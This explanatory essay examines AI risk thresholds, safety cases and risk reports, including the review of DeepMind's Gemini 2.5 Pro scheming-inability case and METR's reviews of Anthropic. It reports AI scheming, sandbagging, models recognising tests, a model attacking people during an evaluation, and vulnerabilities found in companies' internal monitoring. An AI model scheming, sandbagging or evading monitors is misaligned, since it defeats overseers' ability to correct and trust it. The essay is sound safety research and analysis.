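| 1 in 100 million (the target if 10⁻⁸ is right) | 80 | 1 in a million |

Few people would accept a 1% chance of human extinction within a century, although the same annual risk of death for one person is comparable to the ordinary dangers of life. A cap on extinction risk therefore has to be much stricter than a cap on individual risk. How much stricter depends on moral questions that engineers cannot settle by calculation, such as how much the loss of future generations counts.

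The cap also has to cover the total risk. If each new model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a company might call that negligible, but 100 such models would together carry a chance of about 1%. Starr and Whipple describe the same pattern with seat belts. Drivers see almost no danger in a single trip and don't buckle up, though they might if they thought about a lifetime of driving.

A probability cap is thus a coherent way to state how much risk people will tolerate, but it doesn't help anyone prove that an AI system complies. With the methods described above, nobody could show that the chance of losing control is below 1 in 10,000 a year, let alone 1 in 100 million.

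### What developers and lawmakers have decided

AI developers can reply that they publish their own thresholds because no regulator has set any. Google DeepMind also said in its 2025 paper on technical safety that society, not the company, should judge whether a harm is severe. This answers the charge that developers claim a right to decide for everyone, but in practice a company that releases a model has still accepted the risk on behalf of people who had no say.

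Other products have published legal limits. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) point out in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* that US law specifies how much electricity a refrigerator may use in a year. The AI rules of the time set no target values for any measure of risk. New York City, for instance, required independent bias audits of hiring software but set no pass mark.

Newer laws are more specific about the harm than about its probability. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, in which a single incident contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't define this as a probability. The law also wouldn't cover the hospital's software if the software killed one patient a week in separate incidents.

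The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to assess systemic risks, including loss of control, and to explain and justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. Developers still make the first choice of criteria, but regulators can question it. Carlucci and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor the code defines loss of control fully enough for consistent oversight.

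Three major proposals on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Letting the government block models would take the final decision away from the developer, as happened with reactors, but officials would still need a limit on risk and a standard of proof.

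Khlaaf and Myers West want the limit on tolerable risk to come from bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary. These bodies would have to decide how many deaths are acceptable, in which uses, and whose safety counts. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that this could take years or decades.

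## Do the safety cases written for frontier AI meet the engineers' standard?

Once someone has decided how much risk is tolerable, a developer has to show that its system stays within that limit. Many British industries use a safety case to show this. AI researchers began writing safety cases in 2024, and the engineers at York argue that these leave out much of the established safety case method.

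### From reactors to language models

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally demonstrated safety by following design rules. As Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow every rule without assessing its own system thoroughly. Safety cases entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, and Britain introduced safety case regulations for offshore installations in 1992. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence.

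In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments in a safety case for advanced AI into four kinds, which they illustrated with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security company vouches for it (deference). They expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models became more powerful. Deference would eventually mean taking a trusted AI system's word that another system is safe.

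Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators could use safety cases, and the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. Its staff helped write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a detailed template for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

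These papers differ widely on how safe a system must be. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, that the probability of a catastrophe while the system is in use should be below 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a probability below 10⁻⁷ a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a system used for one year, the first limit is 10,000 times looser than the second. Goemans and colleagues set no number because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI.

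### Two ways to draw an argument

Engineers usually draw a safety argument in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly set out in a 1999 doctoral thesis at York, has six kinds of element: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has only the three elements in its name. A small part of the hospital's safety case would look like this in either notation, from top to bottom.

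| GSN | CAE | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | Doctors catch at least 95% of the wrong doses of blood thinners in drafts |
| Strategy | Argument | Infer this from a trial in which the hospital planted wrong doses |
| Goal | Claim | Doctors caught 98% of the planted wrong doses |
| Solution | Evidence | The trial's records, which show that doctors caught 196 of 200 |

With four misses in 200, the hospital can be 95% confident that doctors catch at least 95% of errors under the conditions of the trial. Applying that result to ordinary days assumes that doctors read as carefully then as they did in the trial. GSN would show this condition as an assumption, and CAE would show it as a "side-claim" attached to the argument. Somebody might object that the doctors knew about the trial and took more time. Engineers call such a specific doubt a defeater, and the hospital would have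 to answer it, perhaps by planting a few errors without warning in ordinary weeks.

The word "argument" can cause confusion because in CAE it means the reasoning that connects a claim to whatever supports it, while GSN users often use it to mean the whole structure.

Goemans and colleagues use CAE. They divide cyber risk into familiar and new kinds of attack. For the familiar kinds, they describe particular dangers, such as a novice who uses the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as skilfully as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Testers then give the model "capture the flag" exercises, in which it has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. If the model does badly, the developer infers that it couldn't help much with a real attack. To support this inference, the developer also has to show that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the testers brought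 out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it tools and training it further on similar tasks.

### What the York engineers found missing

Feakins and colleagues point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in other industries. If AI safety cases leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' experience no longer supports using them for AI.

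Their main complaint is about timing. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions and tie each safety case to a "deployment window", the period in which the system will run. Goemans and colleagues also wrote their template for deployment decisions. Feakins and colleagues object that a developer who starts this late can only argue that testers found nothing seriously wrong. A company that drafts its argument before training could leave texts about nerve agents out of the training data. After training, it can test the model, train it further and add filters, but to change the original training data it would have to retrain the model from scratch.

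The charge is fair against the template but less so against Buhl and colleagues. They tell developers to sketch the argument during design, keep evidence as they go, and check after release whether safeguards work as well as the safety case assumed. For instance, if the case relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the share it actually refuses. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it too brief.

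When Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defended safety cases against earlier critics, they rejected as false the premise that companies only ever write them at the end of development. For some of the AI work, though, that premise is close to true.

Feakins and colleagues also found that the cyber template gives no argument linking its claim about new kinds of attack to the evidence for that claim. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues offer as evidence a plan to monitor for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

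The missing step matters. The three documents describe what the company would do after a new attack appeared. To conclude that there is "no unacceptable risk", the developer would also have to argue that monitoring will detect the attack before it does serious damage, and that the company will then withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues doubt both, listing as defeaters that harm could outpace the monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They say a full safety case should address these doubts, but they don't do so themselves.

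The last major omission is the work that should come before the argument: a hazard log and safety requirements that engineers have derived from the hazards. Feakins and colleagues expect a safety case to rest on both, though they accept that deriving requirements is especially hard for frontier AI because the field lacks established standards to derive them from. The cyber template mentions STPA and FMEA as ways to check that the developer has covered all the major risks, but places that check outside its scope.

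They are more generous to developers about hazard logs, which they think developers are well placed to keep because they already publish test results, blog posts and system cards (documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards). That seems too generous, because a blog post, unlike a hazard log, can describe a problem without making anyone responsible for it.

Assurance specialists influenced the template more than these criticisms might suggest. Goemans and colleagues drew on safety case templates for autonomous vehicles that Khlaaf co-wrote in 2021, and thanked one of her co-authors, Robin Bloomfield, for feedback.

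### A target that the safety case sets for itself

Khlaaf and Myers West found a different problem in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Under the framework, the company would use a safety case to set the target for how robust its safeguards should be. They argue that this reverses the order, because the target should exist before anyone writes the safety case.

The hospital example shows why the target should be set before the results are known. Suppose the supplier finds that the dose check stops 90% of dangerous doses, then writes a safety case concluding that 90% is an appropriate target. The system passes, but if the check had stopped only 70%, the supplier could have chosen 70% as the target and the system would still have passed. DeepMind may only have meant that a model needs stronger safeguards if it is more capable or more widely available, which engineers would accept.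 But that reasoning belongs in the risk analysis, where someone other than the developer can challenge the target before the results are in.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object that the framework listed safety cases as a mitigation, alongside measures that reduce risk. Writing a safety case may lead a company to add a safeguard, but it is the safeguard that reduces the risk. If the company lists both as mitigations, it counts the same protection twice.

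### Does York's own argument do better?

Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this are its two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and weapons capabilities. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after release. The goals at the bottom point to evidence, and markers show which claims need a statement of confidence.

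The division into stages deals with the engineers' complaint about timing, and a developer could easily copy it. But the bottom goals rest directly on evidence, a structure that Feakins and colleagues criticised in the cyber template. The notation, GSN, allows this, but a reader still has to work out why the evidence is enough.

Much of that evidence is also published research, such as work on filtering training data, rather than results from a particular system. This is reasonable in an illustration, but the same defence applies to Goemans and colleagues' template, which they presented as a proof of concept. Neither paper contains a finished safety case for a real model.

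The York example is also weak on how much risk remains. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. If the rate fell from 10% to 1%, the risk reduction factor would be 10, which is the bottom of SIL 1, the least demanding level. An engineer would want to know who decided that this reduction was enough for a danger described as catastrophic in the same argument.

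### Paper safety

Safety engineers also disagree about how well safety cases work in their own industries. A Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had recently been judged safe in a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression.

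Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, which he describes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), found that the air force had left the safety case for its Nimrod aircraft to the manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part, and few knew the safety case existed. About 40% of the risks in it were still open or inadequately controlled, including the one that destroyed a Nimrod. Officials nevertheless signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the inquiry's verdict that the safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

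Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety" and thinks diagrams can make it worse. He has seen GSN drawings several yards long, and warns that people find complexity reassuring. Kelly, who did much to establish GSN, gave a similar warning about colourful diagrams that dazzle their readers. Haddon-Cave also agrees with Kelly and McDermid that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. The top goal in the York group's AI example is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, which is closer to arguing that the system is safe.

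Even so, Haddon-Cave considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces keep them, write them in-house with the help of front-line crews, and rename them "risk cases" to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk.

AI researchers took up the name "risk case" and changed its meaning. Clymer and colleagues recommend that an independent group write a risk case against the system, which regulators would read alongside the developer's safety case, as if the AI were on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. They are right about the history, but the ministry's decision about Haddon-Cave's proposal is little evidence about Clymer's different proposal. Kelly listed a shortage of people able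 to challenge a safety case among the classic traps, and a paid opponent would be one way to provide that challenge.

### Looking for evidence that the system is safe

Nancy Leveson has made the best-known argument against safety cases, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Her main concern is confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and an assessor who reads their argument may not notice a danger they left out.

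In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson wrote that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, was unconvinced. He asked in the same discussion why, if confirmation bias is such a serious problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the US authorities don't suffer badly from it.

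A fixed process, such as HAZOP with its guidewords, helps people consider dangers they would rather ignore, but people can also follow it without much thought. Haddon-Cave complained about auditors who checked whether a company had followed the procedure for writing a safety case but never asked whether the safety case made sense.

Other engineers think Leveson overstates the problem. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls her paper a little unbalanced because it gives much more attention to the Nimrod than to writers who found benefits in safety cases. Habli and colleagues reject some of the usual criticisms but consider the one about confirmation bias credible.

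Khlaaf and Myers West think defeaters solved this problem long ago. Defeaters require people making an argument to state what would undermine it. The cyber template admits, for example, that the company's wish to release a model might lead evaluators to choose tasks it does badly on. A reader who sees that doubt in writing can ask for an independent choice of tasks. However, the method works only if someone thinks of each defeater and someone else insists on an answer. The Nimrod safety case recorded many risks that nobody then dealt with.

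Even a case with no unanswered defeaters may be weaker than it looks. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats every claim as simply true or false. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A reader who found each claim convincing might not expect a 40% chance that at least one of them was wrong.

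### Safety cases or risk reports?

AI researchers had noticed some of these dangers themselves. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give false assurance, and advise decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are more robust. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do. Wilkinson agrees that such evidence is hard to get, because major accidents are rare and have many causes. With so little evidence, AI researchers can't rely heavily on the record of other industries, and the York group can't show that following their methods more closely would prevent more accidents.

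The same paper argues that safety cases are useful regardless of that record, because writing down an argument exposes gaps in it. For example, thinking about safety cases drew the attention of Clymer, the 2024 framework's lead author, to faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once millions of people use a model.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects the opposite effect. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because their task would be to explain why a model is safe. He adds that they would face pressure to make the company look good, and that the company probably wouldn't stop if they failed to make the case. Leveson makes the same objection, but here no regulator can refuse a licence.

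Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. A report would collect the evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including security incidents, cases of misaligned behaviour, broken commitments and interviews with staff. It wouldn't have to conclude how high the risk is. Experts with no financial interest in the company would review the report, check what the company had removed before publication, and comment in public. Greenblatt would accept a safety case as one part of the report, where others could criticise it.

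Greenblatt discusses the objection that this shifts the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. People may conclude that a developer should stop if it must make a safety case and can't, but see the same lack of evidence as a reason to carry on if it only has to report what it knows. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and continue anyway. One reader doubted that a new name would make researchers more willing to write about extreme dangers.

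Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing paper safety, and that a proper safety case also gathers evidence about risk throughout development. This defends the method well, but Greenblatt's prediction is about how companies will use it. The Nimrod's manufacturers worked in an industry with decades of experience and still produced a misleading safety case.

Clymer now also prefers risk reports for the near future. They take less work, and companies and politicians are more likely to accept them because they restrict development less.

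Anthropic adopted this format in 2026. Its first, 104-page risk report went through the catastrophic risks one by one, and the company published another in August. OpenAI describes its models' risks and safeguards in system cards. Google DeepMind has stayed closer to the engineers' format and has written a safety case that assurance specialists have reviewed.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that system cards already contain a kind of inability argument, because they report that a model failed certain dangerous tests. That argument is becoming harder to make, as they and Clymer predicted. A developer would struggle to argue in a safety case that a model such as Mythos 5, which tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity evaluation, lacks the ability to help a beginner. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well, and Buhl and colleagues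 warned that no well-established methods existed for supporting either claim.

A risk report would still be useful to the hospital. If the supplier disclosed that, when the notes mention an old dose, its model copies it into three out of 20 drafts, the hospital could use that figure in its own safety case. The hospital would then have to show that the dose check and the doctors catch enough of those errors, which the supplier could not have shown for it.

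## What did assurance specialists find when they reviewed a developer's safety case?

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and eight colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They made no claim about whether it had such goals, because it is easier to show that a model lacks an ability than that it is aligned.

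The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of what the model is and how people are using it, and the ability to act on that knowledge. The argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

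DeepMind supported the second premise with tests. The model did worse than people on tasks requiring stealth and failed tasks requiring situational awareness. For the first premise, DeepMind cited expert opinion on situational awareness and compared the model to an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

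That comparison means the argument isn't purely about inability. In Clymer's diamond example, how skilled a robber has to be depends on how good the guards are. Similarly, DeepMind's standard for stealth depends on how well the company monitors its models.

### Six people, one day a week

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) assessed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers came from the British non-profit Arcadia Impact, City St George's and SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which together came to roughly four months of one person's work. Some had never worked on a safety case before. They had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong explained the intended meaning of the main claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The published review does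 not include a reply from DeepMind.

The specialists used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed from the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. The developer has to justify every step from evidence to claim and answer every doubt, or "defeater". If a doubt remains, somebody must assess the resulting risk and openly accept it. Reviewers look for further defeaters, judge how strongly the evidence supports each claim, and write counter-cases, which argue that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

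Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They also followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system is unsafe, which counters the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the argument.

The review isn't an independent trial of Assurance 2.0, since Bloomfield helped to invent it. Bloomfield and Rushby had also argued before the review that developers should treat AI models as untrusted black boxes. The team saw many of the problems on first reading, a week after studying the method, so the benefit may have come more from knowing what a safety case should contain than from the analysis that followed.

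### What the safety case left undefined

The reviewers looked for the basic information that a safety case in another industry would provide.

| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| What decision does the safety case support? | Possibly the model's release. Google cites it in the model's documentation, but describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory |
| What counts as severe harm? | Examples such as cyberattacks, but no threshold |
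| What is the system? | Perhaps the model alone, perhaps also its tools, memory, filters and overseers |
| Where will people use it? | In "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| How long does the argument hold? | Informally, for "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable conditions that would end it sooner |
| What are the hazards? | Three descriptions of possible sabotage, but no published hazard log, risk targets or estimate of residual risk |

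The first question, what the safety case was for, affects how much the other gaps matter. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged it by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision, and they listed 14 purposes it might have had. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) includes deceptive alignment among the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, and describes an internal council that reviews test results and informs release decisions. The tests may therefore have influenced the release, but that doesn't show that anyone relied on the safety case's argument. If DeepMind meant the safety case only as research, the lack of a hazard log is a minor fault.

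The missing definition of severe harm is a problem in either case, because without one nobody can check a claim that a model cannot cause such harm. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. In the meantime, the reviewers chose their own threshold, based on a New York law and a British government scale: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

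They also drew their own model of the system, with 11 components, including the software that assembles the language model's instructions, its memory, its tools, the monitors, and the people who can step in. DeepMind had mainly tested one component, the language model itself, but the others can change what the whole system can do. For example, a language model may have little information about where it is running until its instructions describe that environment.

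The safety case's four-month period of validity creates another difficulty. DeepMind's argument relied on the model lacking situational awareness and stealth. But situational awareness makes a model more useful, as do some of the skills behind stealth, such as planning and understanding what other people believe, so DeepMind was working to improve these abilities. Four months also leaves little time to act on an outside review. This one took three months and appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case.

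The reviewers judged how strict they should be by asking three questions borrowed from car safety: how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and whether anyone could control it once it began. They rated severity high and controllability uncertain. Exposure depended on what "internal deployment" meant, since Google's staff maintain products such as Android and Chrome, each with billions of users. They concluded that the safety case needed the strictest level of assurance. DeepMind had not published such an analysis.

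### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

A diagram of DeepMind's argument includes the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It lists "threat modelling and examples" as the supporting evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper with the comparison to employees, and neither threat modelling nor examples. They looked for counterexamples and described two in detail.

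Two software failures caused heavy losses without anyone needing to act by stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate, losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

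The CrowdStrike incident contradicts DeepMind's claim as worded. The Knight Capital incident doesn't quite contradict it, because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but it is still a good example of ordinary controls failing.

But both were accidents, and DeepMind's comparison was about employees who sabotage their company. A defender could narrow the claim to say that people under ordinary oversight cannot deliberately cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The two accidents make this narrower claim less plausible without directly contradicting it. Checks that missed an honest mistake would probably also have missed the same change made on purpose. Most of the damage was also immediate, so a saboteur would not have had to stay hidden for long.

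In another respect, it is harder to cause a disaster deliberately than by mistake. Suppose one software change in a million causes a disaster. An industry that makes many millions of changes will have disasters without anyone trying, but a saboteur who picks one change at random has only a one in a million chance of causing one. To do much better, the saboteur has to know which change would do serious damage and whether the usual checks would catch it. For an AI model, that knowledge is a large part of situational awareness.

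The accidents therefore weaken the claim that a model needs exceptional stealth much more than the claim that it needs situational awareness. DeepMind's conclusion about sabotage could still hold without the stealth requirement, as long as the model lacks situational awareness. But the argument would then depend entirely on the tests of situational awareness, and nine of those 11 tests measured essentially the same ability.

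Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues mention a third case, Société Générale, only in passing, but it is closer to what DeepMind had in mind. In January 2008, the French bank lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had concealed. Kerviel wasn't trying to harm the bank, but he deliberately deceived its controllers, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could reply that Kerviel was one of the exceptionally stealthy people its argument allows for. Without a precise definition of "top human-level stealth", nobody can settle whether the case refutes the premise.

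The accidents matter more for the main claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Elsewhere in the paper, DeepMind usually limits the claim to harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that the broader wording was intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is direct evidence against that assumption.

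The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either limit the main claim to scheming or add arguments about other routes to harm. Limiting the claim would exclude the accidents, but someone would then have to write a separate safety case for harm without scheming. The hospital would need that second safety case more, because its model could double a dose without stealth or situational awareness.

### How much the tests prove

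The reviewers assessed the test results by asking how much more likely they would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. Suppose that a model without exceptional stealth would do badly on the tests 95% of the time. Suppose also that a model with exceptional stealth would still do badly 60% of the time, because the tests leave out tools that it has in real use. The ratio is:

0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.6

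In this invented example, someone who had thought it 50% likely that the model lacked the ability would now think it about 61% likely. The reviewers published no actual numbers because their estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The two people who did this work valued it for making them examine the evidence from several angles, but the team described the outputs as "not directly useful".

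DeepMind's second premise has a safety margin, because it holds if the model lacks either of the two abilities. If the tests of each ability had a 10% chance of being misleading, and the errors were independent, both would be misleading only 1% of the time. But the two sets of tests can fail together, like the two protective devices on the chemical tank. A model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could make both misleading. DeepMind raised this doubt itself but did not resolve it.

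The reviewers would prefer an argument that the model lacks both abilities. This would be harder to prove, but the conclusion would still stand if causing harm turned out to require only one of them.

The specialists also object more generally to relying on tests of a model's behaviour. For systems that could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. No known method can do that by testing a black box alone. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, DeepMind would need about 3 billion tests in a row without a failure.

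This standard suits an aircraft's controls better than it suits DeepMind's argument, because DeepMind claimed that the model lacked an ability, not that it would rarely use it. A teacher who sees a student fail to solve simple equations doesn't need a billion exams to conclude that the student can't solve harder ones. But that inference requires the test to be easier than the real task, and DeepMind acknowledged that its tests might be too hard or too specific.

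DeepMind was unusually open about such weaknesses and had already raised ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise the clear structure of the argument, the thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them, and attribute the gaps to the state of the field. They also worry that public criticism might discourage other developers from publishing safety cases.

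The specialists also recommend that when a safety case supports a release, the company should be its author, rather than named employees. The company is responsible for releasing the model, and staff may be uncomfortable having strangers attack work that carries their names.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with much more access than DeepMind's reviewers had. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. The earliest is *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

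In March 2026, METR (2026) reached the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It suspected that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some bad behaviour, partly because the model might recognise when it was being tested. METR was more confident in the conclusion because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

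Two months later, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development, but rejected its argument for that conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including the results of its own tests.

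The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case assessed only whether its argument justified its conclusion. They did not estimate how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro was, and they write that their counter-cases "do not attempt to show that severe harm will occur". Their findings therefore do not rule out that DeepMind was right about the model.

Anthropic's August 2026 report is also structured differently from DeepMind's safety case. The claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities is only the first of eight claims about misalignment. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm. If a model turned out to have strong covert abilities, Anthropic could still rely on the other claims, whereas DeepMind's argument fails if the model has both stealth and situational awareness.

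METR has also gathered direct evidence about oversight, which DeepMind took for granted in its argument. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. Neither exercise concerned DeepMind, but they make it harder to assume that oversight inside an AI company is strong. Google took part in a METR pilot assessment of several companies early in the year, but METR cautions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

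Reviewers have had different terms of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but removed nothing from it.

Anthropic provided extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October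 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made these redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. By contrast, anyone can compare the review of DeepMind's safety case with the argument DeepMind published.

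## Does safety engineering fit systems that may act against their operators?

Many AI safety researchers worry that powerful models could behave more like saboteurs than like faulty parts, and some of them doubt that safety engineering is the right field to learn from. A corroded valve on a chemical tank may stick at the worst possible moment, but only by chance, while a saboteur who wants the tank to explode will wait for that moment.

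### Simple systems with opaque parts

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made the best-known version of this argument in a 2024 post on *Buck's Shortform*. He argued that safety engineers mostly work on extremely complicated systems, where the main difficulty is managing complexity. An airliner has a huge number of parts, but engineers understand them and can test them. An AI system may be just one or two models with some ordinary software around them, so it is fairly simple, but nobody understands the models well. Shlegeris added that all the risks AI companies want to address with safety cases involve an adversary, which may be a person, the model itself or both.

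He therefore thought it very unclear whether AI safety should take inspiration from safety cases. He knew of attempts to adapt them to deal with attackers, but considered this work experimental. He also thought information security was a poor analogy because, although it deals with attackers, it too is mostly about managing complexity. In the discussion, one participant suggested comparing AI with insider threats, such as the trader who hid his positions from Société Générale.

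Shlegeris's description fits a powerful model working inside an AI company better than it fits the hospital. Several of the hospital faults found using HAZOP were in the software around the model and could arise without anyone intending them. Carlucci and colleagues found many ways for engineers, safety staff and procedures to fail together even inside an AI company, so complexity has to be managed there too.

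### A gap in skill or a feature of the subject?

Adam Scholl replied that the inability to make strong safety cases for AI is "a skill issue, not an inherent property of the domain". Alignment research was traditionally meant to provide the missing skill by finding ways to stop AI systems from becoming adversaries. Shlegeris conceded that he had assumed a safety case must treat the AI as an adversary, when in theory it need not. A developer might instead show that the model is trustworthy, which is one of the four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe.

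The concession makes little difference for now, because no developer has a well-established method for showing that a capable model is trustworthy. It also does not cover human attackers, who would still be a problem even if the model were perfectly aligned.

Scholl also thought the difference between AI and aircraft was a reason to keep comparing them. There may not be enough time to become as confident in powerful AI as people are in a single airliner, and Scholl thought it useful to notice how far that is from what humanity normally accepts. Shlegeris agreed that the situation was "horrifying". Seth Herd suggested that developers start writing safety cases while it was still easy, for models such as GPT-4. Herd wanted the practice to be normal before developers reached a much more dangerous model, for which they would be unable to write a safety case without real progress in alignment.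 Shlegeris doubted that competing companies and countries would wait.

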